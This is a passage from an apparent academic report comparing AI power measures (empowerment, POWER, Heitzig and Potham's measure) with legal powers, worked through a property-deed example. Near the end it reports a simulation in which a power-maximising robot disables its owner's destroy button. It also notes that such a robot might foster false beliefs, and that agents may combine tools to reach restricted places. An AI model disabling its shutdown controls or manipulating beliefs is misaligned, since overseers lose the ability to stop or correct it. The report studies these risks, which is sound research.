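How the model succeeded would matter, and one way to find out is to change a rule and ask for a forecast before any court has applied the new one. If parliament requires three witnesses for a deed instead of two, a model that only extends past patterns will keep predicting that courts will uphold deeds with two, while a model that can use the text of the new statute should change its forecasts on the day the statute takes effect, as a competent lawyer would. Its success would then depend on judges treating what parliament enacts as a reason for deciding, which is how Hart explained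 why their decisions are predictable. The model can predict decisions this way without accepting the rule, as can a foreign observer of Danish courts.

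## How measures of control over the world count enforcement, 2005 to 2026

To measure an owner's power from a forecast that officials will act on 95 deeds in 100, we still have to decide how to count the things she could choose and how much to deduct for the five failures. Since 2005, researchers in artificial intelligence have published several formulas that do this kind of counting. They wrote them with robots and simulated creatures in mind, but each formula uses the probabilities of what will happen after someone acts. Those probabilities depend partly on officials, so the formulas could turn Corbin's prediction into a number.

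### Three formulas

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would work for any animal or robot. They observed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money in a bank account for a person all bring more options. (The last example already depends on enforcement, since a bank balance is a legal claim against the bank.) To measure options, they borrowed from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as messages it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as messages it receives:

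Empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor reading)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the reading gives about the actions. The maximum, which information theorists call the channel capacity, is taken over every possible way of choosing actions at random. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different readings, and zero if every action leads to the same reading. In a later survey, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that the formula covers only potential influence, so an agent can have a high score without using any of that influence.

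Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represented a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The average is over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward is for being stuck in a dead end, an agent already there has the most POWER.

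Heitzig and Potham, in their paper of August 2026, represent a goal as a set of states and calculate power in two steps. The first gives a person's capability of reaching one goal:

Capability = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise γ × expected capability at the next step

If the process ends before she reaches the goal, her capability is zero. The result is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The second step combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

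Power = log2 of the sum of (capability^ζ) over all possible goals

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from a list of requirements. Adding an unreachable goal should not change the score. A choice between two certain outcomes should score higher than a choice between two coin tosses, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. The scores for unrelated choices should add up, so they use a logarithm. For example, an owner who can deal with her house in three ways and her car in three ways has nine combinations, and log2 9 is twice log2 3. They admit that the first formula is less well justified, because their requirements allow several forms and they chose the simplest.

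Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2 for reasons of symmetry. Someone who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty scores log2 k. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever she does, she scores (1 − ζ) × log2 k. They think complete dependence on chance should score as far below zero as complete control scores above it, which requires ζ = 2.

They also combine the scores of different people, in a way that gives the least powerful the most weight:

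Population power = −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. If ξ is 2, no amount of power gained by three people with 1 bit each can make up for a fourth person losing her only bit.

### Where the registrar enters the model

Klyubin and colleagues divide the world into an agent's actuators, its sensors and "the rest of the system". Registrars, judges and bailiffs belong to the rest of the system, along with the weather and door locks. They affect empowerment only by changing how likely each sensor reading is after each action.

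This definition has odd consequences for legal powers. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent perceives, so an owner who signs her house over to A, emigrates and never hears what happened gets no empowerment from the deed. The formula also covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it covers a week and the bailiff comes after a month, the deed has no measured effect on who lives in the house. Later researchers often replace the agent's sensor reading with the state of the world, which solves the first problem but not the second.

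Turner and colleagues' model has a single agent and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each of the agent's actions. The officials' conduct is again part of the environment, so if the registrar works more slowly on Fridays, the state has to include the day of the week.

Heitzig and Potham let the modeller treat officials either as part of the transition probabilities or as people whose behaviour the model describes separately. In the second case, the formula averages an official's conduct over the goals she might have. If a registrar would enter A's name under 19 of 20 equally likely goals, the owner can count on her with probability 0.95. This fits Hart's picture of officials quite well, because most registrars enter the names on valid deeds whatever else they want.

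The empowerment formula can also include a separate official. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, do this for a robot that interacts with a person. They weight each possible robot action by its probability and add up the results. The modeller must therefore fix the other agent's behaviour beforehand. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several that interact.

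The owner's behaviour also affects her score under Heitzig and Potham's measure, but not under the other two, which assume that she could make the best use of every option. Heitzig and Potham model what a real person would do to pursue each goal, including her mistakes and her beliefs about other people. A worker in California who wrongly thinks that a noncompete clause binds her might turn down a competitor's job that she wants. This lowers her measured power, although the law and the courts leave her free to go. Corbin's prediction concerned only what officials would do, so it left out the person's own behaviour.

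Mistakes have a similar effect. Heitzig and Potham imagine a person who wants a robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong order one time in ten. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, her capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, and 0.96 if it asks once for confirmation and starts again when she doesn't confirm. More questions would lower it again. Rules that require witnesses may work in the same way, by giving people a chance to notice they are signing the wrong thing. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the formula for empowerment doesn't account for human error.

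### The deed in numbers

None of these papers discusses deeds, so this example is the report's own. An owner has one chance to sign her house over to A, sign it over to B, or sign nothing. If she signs, officials carry out the deed with probability q, and otherwise nothing changes. She makes no mistakes, and the discount for delay is negligible.

For Heitzig and Potham's measure, let her possible goals be "A occupies", "B occupies" and "no change". Her capability is q for each of the first two goals and 1 for the third. With an exponent of 2, her power is

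log2(q² + q² + 1) = log2(1 + 2q²).

If officials never fail, this is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. At q = 0.95 it is log2 2.805, or 1.49 bits, the same as choosing freely among 2.8 certain outcomes. It falls to 0.58 bits at q = 0.5 and to zero if officials ignore every deed.

Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so some goal always holds already and the score can never be negative. Without the "no change" goal, the owner would score 1 bit if officials were perfectly reliable and −1 bit if they carried out half the deeds.

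To calculate empowerment, imagine that the owner picks what to sign at random. She signs something with probability p, divided equally between A and B. Write h(x) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability x, which is −x log2 x − (1 − x) log2(1 − x). There are then two amounts to compare:

- Before we know what she signed, our uncertainty about who will occupy the house is h(pq) + pq. The first term is for whether anyone new moves in, and the second is for whether it is A or B.
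- Once we know what she signed, we are uncertain only about whether officials will carry out a deed, which comes to p × h(q) on average.

The difference between them is the mutual information. Choosing the p that makes it largest gives

Empowerment = log2(1 + 2q(1 − q)^((1 − q)/q)).

At q = 0.95, the exponent (1 − q)/q is about 0.053, and 0.05 to that power is about 0.854. Multiplying by 2 × 0.95 gives 1.62, and adding 1 gives 2.62, whose base-2 logarithm is about 1.39 bits. To reach this maximum, the owner would have to sign a document giving away the house about 65 per cent of the time, choosing A or B with equal probability. Owners do not give away houses at random, and the random choice only serves to measure how well the outcomes reflect her actions.

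To calculate the owner's POWER, suppose that whoever ends up in the house stays there for good, and that the reward for each of the three outcomes is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If officials carry out deeds, which happens with probability q, the owner gets the best of the three rewards, which averages 3/4. If they don't, she gets the reward for no change, which averages 1/2. Averaged over both cases, her POWER is 1/2 + q/4.

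| Chance that officials carry out a deed | Heitzig and Potham's measure, in bits | Empowerment, in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0.738 |
| 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

All three scores rise with q, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a general reason. It treats measures such as POWER and empowerment as different ways of scoring the set of futures that an agent could bring about. More reliable officials enlarge this set for the owner. She can still get any mixture of outcomes she could get before, and some new ones, so no reasonable score should fall.

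The measures differ in how much weight they give enforcement. When officials start to fail one time in twenty, the owner loses about 6 per cent of her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure and 12 per cent of her empowerment. These percentages come from the formulas, and we couldn't work out which is right from any fact about registrars. POWER also gives her a score of 0.5 when she can't change anything, because it includes the reward she would get anyway. Oberman objects to POWER partly for this reason, arguing that a measure of power should reflect the ability to steer events, not good luck.

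Heitzig and Potham's measure can also count luck as power. Suppose A is certain to move in next month, and the owner can do nothing about it. "No change" holds today and "A occupies" will hold next month, so each counts as 1. The owner therefore scores log2 2, or 1 bit, although she controls nothing. Her empowerment, by contrast, is zero. Corbin's formula avoids this mistake by comparing what officials would do if she signed with what they would do if she didn't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adapt Heitzig and Potham's measure by excluding goals that already hold, which makes the owner's score zero.

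The result also depends on the list of goals. If we add "somebody new occupies", which either deed would achieve, an owner with perfectly reliable officials goes from 1.58 to 2 bits without gaining any legal power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every possible state its own goal. But the result then depends on the list of states, since someone still has to decide whether "A occupies with a dog" is a separate state.

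The owner's score also depends on how many attempts she gets. At q = 0.5, she scores 0.58 bits with only one attempt, and 1.55 bits if she can sign a new deed whenever officials fail, with a discount of 1 per cent per attempt. So if she can retry, an office that loses half its post barely reduces her power. That seems right for a careless registry, but it assumes that one failure is no evidence about whether officials will fail again.

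Oberman proposes a stricter definition of a person's power, as what that person can guarantee whatever another agent does, and applies it to people who rely on an AI adviser. If we applied it to registrars and assumed they could ignore any deed, signing a deed would guarantee the owner nothing in any country with human officials. Counting legal powers by their enforcement therefore requires using what officials are likely to do rather than the worst they could do.

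### Structure, meaning and promises

The deed example fits Heitzig and Potham's description of their measure as structural rather than semantic, because once we have q, we can calculate the owner's score without knowing that the paper is a deed.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a model of human behaviour that could supply q. In it, a person sometimes acts out of habit and sometimes weighs up her options. Three parts of the model, which they call "semantically loaded", reflect social norms: her habits, her beliefs about how others will behave, and how often she relies on habit. They add that systems based on language models already understand such norms.

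So a legal concept can be absent from the formula and still be needed to work out the numbers that go into it. For example, to predict how a registrar will treat deeds after parliament changes the number of witnesses a deed needs, a program needs some grasp of what counts as a valid deed. We therefore can't use the measure to show that someone could predict enforcement without understanding law, though this isn't an objection to the matching claim.

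Heitzig and Potham treat promises more structurally, as binding commitments that remove actions from the list of things a robot can do. They prove that a robot that could bind itself would generally do well to commit in advance to what it was going to do anyway, because people could then plan around it. A human promise doesn't remove any actions, so an owner who promises A the house can still give it to B. To cover human promises, the model needs the probability that the promiser will keep her word, which plays the same role as q. A's power rises if the owner is likely to keep her word, even if no court would make her. If A dies the same night, A's power doesn't rise, so the measure never registers the promise.

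### A registry that swaps the names

Heitzig and Potham argue informally that a robot using their measure would tend to follow social norms that help people reach their goals. If most people expect others to follow such a norm, they will usually plan around it and follow it themselves, so a robot that broke it would upset their plans and lower their power. They say a simple robot maximising empowerment would ignore norms.

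The deed example illustrates this contrast. Suppose a robot runs the land registry, and people expect it to give the house to the person named on the deed. Instead, it gives the house to B when the owner signs for A, and to A when she signs for B. It still carries out 95 per cent of deeds. The owner's empowerment stays at 1.39 bits, because her signature affects who moves in as much as before. But if she doesn't know about the swap, she can no longer get either A or B into the house on purpose. Both capabilities fall to zero and only "no change" remains, so her power is zero bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure.

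Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use "goal revelation" to mean how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that rearranging which outcome follows from the pursuit of which goal leaves goal revelation unchanged but can reduce every capability to zero. They compare this with scrambling the keys of a device that helps someone control a computer.

But the contrast weakens if the owner finds out about the swap. She can then sign for B when she wants A to have the house, and Heitzig and Potham's measure returns to 1.49 bits. Oberman's set of possible futures is the same with or without the swap. So the robot has a reason to respect the usual meaning of a deed only because people expect it to, and it would have the same reason to follow the opposite convention if everyone learned that one.

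It also seems that a robot maximising empowerment would not ignore norms altogether, because norms make people more predictable, which can raise empowerment. Suppose the registry picks A or B at random whenever the owner signs for either of them. Her empowerment falls to 0.86 bits because her choice of name no longer matters, so the robot has a reason to be consistent. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related finding from simulations of several moving agents. When one agent could not accurately predict another's behaviour, interacting with it lowered the first agent's empowerment, so agents that maximised their own empowerment avoided collisions.

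| What the robot does with a signed deed (q = 0.95) | Empowerment, in bits | Heitzig and Potham's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the name on it | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Swaps the names, and the owner doesn't know | 1.39 | 0 |
| Swaps the names, and the owner knows | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Picks A or B at random | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Empowerment also counts choices that don't matter to a person, which is a more serious weakness than its indifference to the swap. A registry that ignored every deed but let the owner choose the colour of her file from eight options would give her 3 bits of empowerment, almost twice as much as a registry that carries out every deed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, a robot can either let a person work seven switches that are irrelevant to her goals, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment, or help her reach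 any of four goals, which gives her 3.7. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem if the list of goals includes only who occupies the house, but it counts the file colours too if every state is a goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show how to get a number from records of what has already happened, which may be more practical for a real registry. Let P be the share of people who got what they were trying to get, and let c be the share who would have got it if outcomes had nothing to do with what they wanted. Goal revelation is then at least

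P × log2(P/c) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P)/(1 − c)).

If a third of owners want A in the house, a third want B and a third want no change, then c is 1/3. A registry that carries out 95 per cent of deeds as written has a P of about 0.97, which gives 1.34 bits. If the registry secretly swaps the names, only the owners who want no change succeed, so P is also 1/3 and the result is zero bits. The calculation requires a record of what people wanted as well as what they signed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure for monitoring but warn against training a system to maximise it, since that would corrupt the measurement.

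Heitzig and Potham also point out that a robot maximising their measure might encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if those beliefs would help them achieve more. For example, it might tell everyone that bailiffs always come, because neighbours who believe this respect each other's property deeds. They suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs differ from its predictions. Without such a penalty, a false belief in enforcement could raise the score as much as real enforcement.

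### Measuring power when the rules are given

Economists have another way to measure power, which starts from the rules. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, studies mechanisms, meaning procedures that turn people's stated preferences into an outcome. It considers only mechanisms in which nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could produce by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay the same.

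A person's freedom can be measured by counting the outcomes on her menu that differ in ways that matter to her, and her power over other people by counting those that differ in ways that matter to them. Under the rule on deeds, an owner who cares who gets her house has three outcomes on her menu: A gets it, B gets it, or nothing changes. Her power over B is 2, because she can decide whether B gets the house.

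The logarithm of three is 1.58 bits, which is also what Heitzig and Potham's measure gives when officials never fail. But Basteck and Lojkine's method has no q. Their mechanism specifies an outcome for every combination of preferences, and that outcome always happens, so nobody has to predict whether a registrar will enter the name. Even if officials carried out only half of all deeds, the owner's menu would still contain three outcomes. Their method therefore measures the power that the rules give her, while the other measures reflect what she can expect to achieve.

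A menu of outcomes seems closer to how lawyers think about powers, but it differs from a legal power because it depends on what other people want, even when the rules are fixed. Basteck and Lojkine give a voter choosing between Yes and No a menu of two outcomes if her vote would decide the result, and of one outcome if it wouldn't. If the others have already settled the matter by a large majority, her menu has only one outcome, although she has the same legal right to vote as everyone else. On a committee of three, where each of the other two is equally likely to vote either way, her vote is decisive half the time, so her menu contains 1.5 outcomes on average.

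A mechanism also doesn't have to consist of legal rules. One mechanism that Basteck and Lojkine study is serial dictatorship, in which the first person picks any object, the second picks from what is left, and so on. A housing office could use it to allocate flats according to a statutory waiting list. They mention a counterpart for divisible goods, the "jungle" model that economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2007, in which stronger people can take what they want from weaker ones. The first person on the waiting list and the strongest person in the jungle both have the largest menu, but only the first has a legal power.

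## Where measured control and legal power come apart

The first person on a housing list and the strongest person in the jungle can have menus of the same size, so menu size doesn't distinguish priority under a rule from physical strength. Scores based on world states have the same weakness, as we can see by changing one fact at a time in the example of the deed.

In each case below except the last, someone has three possible goals (A occupies the house, B occupies it, or nothing changes), and an effective act succeeds with probability 0.95. The scores come from Heitzig and Potham's formula, which is log2(1 + 2q²) for this example. In the last case, which concerns a debt, the possible goals are that the debtor pays and that he doesn't.

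| Case | Person scored | Score, in bits | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid deed and ordinary officials | Owner | 1.49 | She has the power, and her deed transfers the house |
| A gunman who can install A or B | Gunman | 1.49 | He has no power, and the house stays hers |
| A valid deed that bribed officials ignore | Owner | 0 | She has the power, and her deed transfers the house |
| A forged deed that the registrar accepts | Forger | 1.49 | He has no power, and the house stays hers |
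| An order that a higher court later quashes | Judge | 1.49 | He had no jurisdiction, though the order binds until the higher court quashes it |
| Release of a debt that nobody could collect | Creditor | 0 | She has the power, and her release ends the debt |

The gunman, the forger and the judge all score as high as an owner with a valid deed. An employer whose unenforceable noncompete clause keeps a worker at home would also score above zero. The matching claim always allowed for some error, but these errors, unlike a registrar's occasional slip, arise from force, fraud and corruption, when people especially need to know who has the right to do what.

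### Waiting for the police and the appeal court

The gunman's success may not last. If the neighbours call the police, A could be out of the house again by the weekend. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats a goal as attained as soon as it holds, so one afternoon with A in the living room is enough, however far ahead we look. We can fix this by putting a date in the goal, such as "A occupies the house a year from now". The discount for delay then lowers every score by the same amount, so comparisons between people still work. If the gunman has a one in ten chance of keeping his choice in place for a year, he scores 0.03 bits.

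This repair makes the gunman's lack of legal power depend on the police. Where they have stopped enforcing the law, his score returns to 1.49 bits, although he has no more right to dispose of the house than before. A reductionist could count only control that works through officials, but would then have to say who the officials are.

Another way to tell the gunman from the owner is to replace each with someone else who makes the same movements. A gun works for whoever holds it, so the gunman's replacement could still get A into the house. The owner's replacement could make the same marks on the paper, but they would have no effect once the registrar knew who had signed. We could run this test in a model that contains only states and probabilities, but it wrongly groups a gang leader whose men obey nobody else with the owner.

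Looking a year ahead also helps with the county court judge who ruled on land outside his jurisdiction. Suppose the bailiff carries out the judge's order with probability 0.95, and a higher court quashes it whenever the losing party appeals. If losers appeal four times in five, the order has a 19 per cent chance of lasting, and the judge scores 0.10 bits. If they appeal only one time in five, perhaps because lawyers cost too much, he scores 1.11 bits, even though his jurisdiction is the same.

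A year is also the wrong period for many powers. A woman who lets a guest into her garden for the afternoon changes what he is permitted to do, but a score based on next year would not reflect that change. To choose a suitable period, we must know how long her permission was supposed to last, which is part of its normative effect.

### Officials who take bribes or miss a forgery

The best repair for the case of the bribed officials is to base the score on what officials typically do instead of what these officials will do. If 95 in 100 deeds across the country go through, we set q at 0.95 and the owner scores 1.49 bits again. The score now matches the law but not her situation, because she can't get anyone into the house. A machine that used the repaired score to protect people's power would register no loss when someone bribed the registrar.

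Defining what is typical is also hard. In a corrupt district, registrars may typically ignore every deed filed without a bribe. We could average over only honest registrars, but then we need to know which influences are improper, as with Hart's offender who bribed the court.

A good forgery would fool most honest registrars, so averaging over them doesn't help. A better measure uses what the registrar would do if she knew who had physically signed the deed. She would reject the forgery, so the forger's score falls to zero. Unlike the other repairs, this one gives the correct result for the forgery without mentioning rights or duties, because who moved the pen is a physical fact.

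However, the reductionist still has to decide what else to tell the registrar. If we tell her everything, she will also learn that an owner signed a genuine deed in anger and regrets it. Our forecast then depends on which facts she considers relevant, and she decides that by applying the rule on deeds. The repaired score also no longer shows that the forger decides who moves in, which the original score got right. If the owner lives abroad, the forger's choice may stand for years.

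### A debt that nobody could collect

Suppose a woman has lent a friend £500 and would never sue him for it. If she signs a valid release, he no longer owes her anything. Heitzig and Potham's formula measures what she could achieve if she wanted to, so her unwillingness to sue doesn't affect her score. Before the release, she could get the money through a court with probability 0.95, so her score falls from 0.93 bits to zero when she signs.

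The formula does not detect the release if the friend has no money and never will. Suing him would get her nothing, so she scores zero whether or not she releases him. The release still ends his legal duty.

We can fix this by counting legal records as part of the state of the world. The creditor can then bring about either "the file contains a release" or "the file contains no release", and if those are the only goals on the list, she scores 1 bit. But someone has to make the list. If we follow Heitzig and Potham's suggestion and treat every possible state as a goal, the list automatically includes the release, but it also includes legally irrelevant details such as the colour of the folder. Forgers can put papers in files too, so the list must also distinguish genuine papers from false ones.

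A measure that needs such a list may not reduce legal power to anything, but it can still support the matching claim, which requires only a reliable stand-in for legal power.

The list is a bigger problem for the existence claim, because it already specifies which documents change what people owe, and the reduction was supposed to explain that. A reductionist would prefer to derive the list from enforcement, by saying that a record matters if altering it changes what officials do. The release passes this test, because without it a court would give judgment against the penniless friend, even though the bailiff would collect nothing. But the forged deed also passes, since the registrar acts on it, and the valid deed fails where officials have taken bribes.

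We could correct both results by asking which records honest and well-informed officials would accept as binding. That would bring us close to Hart's theory, in which legal power rests on what officials accept. It might still reduce legal power to facts about people, but no longer to predicted enforcement.

### A robot that scores its own obedience

The officials in these cases are other people, whose conduct an observer can try to forecast, but Heitzig and Potham designed their measure for a robot that acts as well as observes. In their formula, a person's chance of reaching a goal depends partly on the robot's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each state. If the robot runs the land registry, the owner's score therefore depends on whether the robot will carry out her deed. The same applies to people's authority over the robot, such as authority to give it orders or switch it off.

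Hart's judge could not find out what the law was by predicting her own decision, and the robot is in a similar position. The owner has 1.58 bits of power if the robot will always carry out her deeds, and none if it will ignore them. By this calculation, a robot that ignores her signature never overrides her power, because she had none. A human registrar who ignored it would at least appear in the robot's model as unreliable.

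The calculation is still possible because Heitzig and Potham assume a finite model in which no state recurs, so we can start with the last decision and work backwards. The robot tends to choose actions that lead to states in which people have more power. Heitzig and Potham argue that it will therefore eventually obey a command, since the person couldn't otherwise attain the goal. They also recognise that a model used for making decisions will sometimes affect what it predicts, and suggest asking it counterfactual questions instead.

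The robot's obedience is less certain than this suggests, because the robot enters a name only after the owner has signed. Suppose she has signed for A. The robot has no beliefs about her actual goal, and it compares actions only by the futures they could lead to. If people will have as much power with A in the house as with B, it is equally likely to enter either name. In a model that includes this, the owner has only 0.58 bits before she signs. The robot might even favour leaving the deed in a tray, because an owner who can still give her house away has more options than one who already has.

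A binding commitment would solve this problem. If the robot has committed itself to entering whatever name is on the deed, it can enter only A once the owner has signed for A, and she has her full 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham's robot that asks for confirmation also relies on such a commitment, binding itself in advance to obey a confirmed order.

Their more general result is that a robot does at least as well by its own objective if it commits itself to the policy it would follow anyway. The result holds for a robot dealing with one perfectly rational person whose goals do not depend on whether the robot makes a commitment. The proof compares two futures in which the robot behaves identically. In the first, the person is unsure what the robot will do, and in the second, she knows because it has committed itself. Any plan that would work in the first future would work equally well in the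 second, and her knowledge may help her find a better one. Each of her capabilities is therefore at least as high with the commitment, and so is the robot's objective, because the rest of the formula rises with her capabilities.

The proof shows why it helps people if a robot is predictable, but a predictable robot need not be obedient. A robot that was going to throw away every deed could also help the owner by committing itself to do so, because she would then know not to bother finding witnesses. Heitzig and Potham assume that, without a commitment, the robot would follow the policy that maximises its objective from the outset, and carrying out deeds does better by that standard than ignoring them. But a robot that chooses one step at a time could abandon this policy as soon as the owner had signed. A commitment from such a robot would have to change what it was going to do, as well as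 let the owner know what to expect.

A commitment to obey also does not determine who has the authority to give orders. If the robot committed to entering the name given on any deed that looks valid, the forger's score would rise as much as the owner's.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of stop buttons shows how far authority and measured control can diverge. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is helping her and 90 if she has paused or destroyed it. Each working button gives her one more bit. The robot leaves the pause button working if it estimates the chance that she will press it at less than about one in eleven. But it disables the destroy button unless the chance that she would use it is negligible.

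She may own this robot and have the legal right to scrap it. In the calculation, that right adds only the one bit that comes from the button, and it adds nothing once the robot has disabled the button.

### Acts that count as other acts

Some logicians avoid these problems by recording legal facts separately from physical ones. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's "A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power" (1996) analyses these powers through the relation "counts as". Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich's *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* gives the example of a department in which a secretary's signature counts as her employer's. The same signature might have no legal effect at another institution, such as a bank.

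In Jones and Sergot's notation, this relation has the form

X ⇒s Y,

where s is the institution. For the deed, X is "the owner makes these marks in front of witnesses", Y is "the house passes to A", and s is the local law. If the relation holds and the owner makes the marks, then under that law the house passes to A. The formula contains no probability and does not mention a bailiff.

These relations can also form chains. Yamada's *Count-as Conditionals* discusses a principle that allows this within a single institution. If making the marks counts as signing the deed, and signing the deed counts as giving away the house, then making the marks counts as giving away the house. An observer who knows the rules can therefore infer a change of ownership from the movement of a pen without predicting anything.

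In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard compare this relation with ordinary causation. Their model lists physical and institutional facts separately, and people can change institutional facts only by doing something physical that counts as changing them. If Jack shoots Joe, his shot causes Joe's death whatever role Jack has. But certain gestures at a Catholic wedding count as marrying the couple only if the person making them has the role of priest.

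A model of this kind can classify every case in the table correctly. The forger's marks cause the registrar to type, but they do not count as a transfer because he is not the owner. The owner's valid deed counts as a transfer even if it causes nothing further. The model gets these answers right because someone who knew the law wrote the rules into it, so it cannot explain what makes those rules law. Herzig and colleagues also keep the rules fixed, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their model could not represent a parliament that changes the law on deeds.

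Separate records preserve distinctions that a single score would lose, such as the one between permission and power. According to Sileno and colleagues, a man who leaves the Catholic priesthood keeps his sacramental powers under canon law but is no longer permitted to use them. If he uses one anyway, the act can still take effect. Conversely, a person may have permission to smoke without needing any institutional power to do it.

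Programmers need these distinctions too. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a language for checking conduct against laws and contracts, which distinguishes physical ability, permission and power, as Hohfeld did.

Adding a label for power to a program achieves much less. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise a model in which one entry gives any professor the power to place a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. The model specifies who holds the power but not what it is to exercise it. Jones and colleagues accept that software may need simplified concepts, provided that its designers first identify what they are leaving out.

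### The broker who went bankrupt

In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues deliberately measured only practical control. One of their measures, the Shapley–Shubik index, reflects how often a person's arrival makes a group able to finish a job. If only the owner can sign a deed and only the registrar can record it, the index gives each of them one half, although the registrar has no say in who gets the house. Marino and colleagues note that people often reduce institutional power to practical power in this way, which fails to separate the material aspects of power from the institutional ones.

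A follow-up paper from October, *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes measured control from legal power. It uses a simplified example loosely based on a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a contractual power to sell them for her. She can instruct him to sell, or she can terminate the arrangement. A creditor can make the broker bankrupt and then seize the goods.

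The physical side of the model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for things such as the goods. An action can happen only when the tokens it needs are in place, and it may use them up. The legal side is a list of the powers and duties that people hold at the moment, with rules that update the list after each action:

| Event | Powers and duties that begin | Powers and duties that end |
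|---|---|---|
| Start | Owner's powers to instruct and terminate; broker's power to sell; creditor's power to make the broker bankrupt | None |
| Owner instructs the broker | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Broker sells | None | Broker's duty to sell |
| Owner terminates | None | Broker's power to sell; owner's power to terminate |
| Creditor makes the broker bankrupt | Creditor's power to seize the goods | Broker's power to sell; creditor's power to make him bankrupt |
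| Creditor seizes the goods | None | Creditor's power to seize them |

These rules can produce odd results, depending on the order of events. If the owner gives her instruction and the broker then sells the goods, his duty ends, but according to the table he still has the power to sell, although he has nothing left to sell. Marino and colleagues call a power "ungrounded" when its holder can no longer exercise it in any way.

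If the creditor makes the broker bankrupt before the sale, the broker loses his power to sell. But the goods are still on his shelf, and he can still physically sell them once the owner instructs him to. He then has an "illegitimate ability", an ability that none of his powers covers. If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker has a duty to sell goods he no longer has. These mismatches can arise without anyone breaking a rule.

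The gunman and the forger have illegitimate abilities in this sense. The owner in the corrupt district is a harder case. She can still sign her deed, so if signing is the act her power covers, that power counts as grounded even though no official will respond. Marino and colleagues state that their condition concerns whether someone could exercise a power in future and does not guarantee the result.

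The paper's method is intended partly for teams of AI agents. The paper cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform as a warning. It says that agents authorized to use certain tools may combine those tools' effects to get into places the designers meant to keep closed.

Marino and colleagues prove a lemma that the legal rules in their model never change what people are physically able to do. After each action, the rules update the list of powers and duties, but nothing on the list can block the next action. Any physically possible sequence of actions is therefore possible under any set of rules, so people can always reach the same physical situations and do the same things in them.

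The two kinds of mismatch therefore need different repairs, at least if a repair may only take something away. A new rule that a sale ends the broker's power to sell would remove the leftover power. No new rule can remove his ability to sell after bankruptcy, so the physical process has to change. In the repaired model, bankruptcy uses up a token that he needs in order to sell.

We could also remove the mismatch by giving the bankrupt broker the legal power to sell. Marino and colleagues exclude such changes unless there is an independent reason for them, because they could legitimize a design flaw instead of fixing it.

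The lemma concerns only what can happen, not how likely it is, so it does not prove that legal power has nothing to do with physical control. Suppose buyers check a public list of bankrupts, and the broker's chance of completing a sale falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when his name appears on it. He can still make a sale, so the lemma holds. But if his possible goals are "sold" and "unsold", his score on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 0.86 bits to 0.01. Marino and colleagues suggest that a version of their diagrams with probabilities could measure how likely people are to exercise their powers, but leave this to future work.

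The proof also keeps the physical model fixed while the rules vary. In a real country, a new law on bankrupt brokers would probably change what buyers, banks and bailiffs do, so the physical model would have to change too. A defender of the matching claim can therefore accept the lemma and still expect legal power to show up in people's chances of getting what they want.

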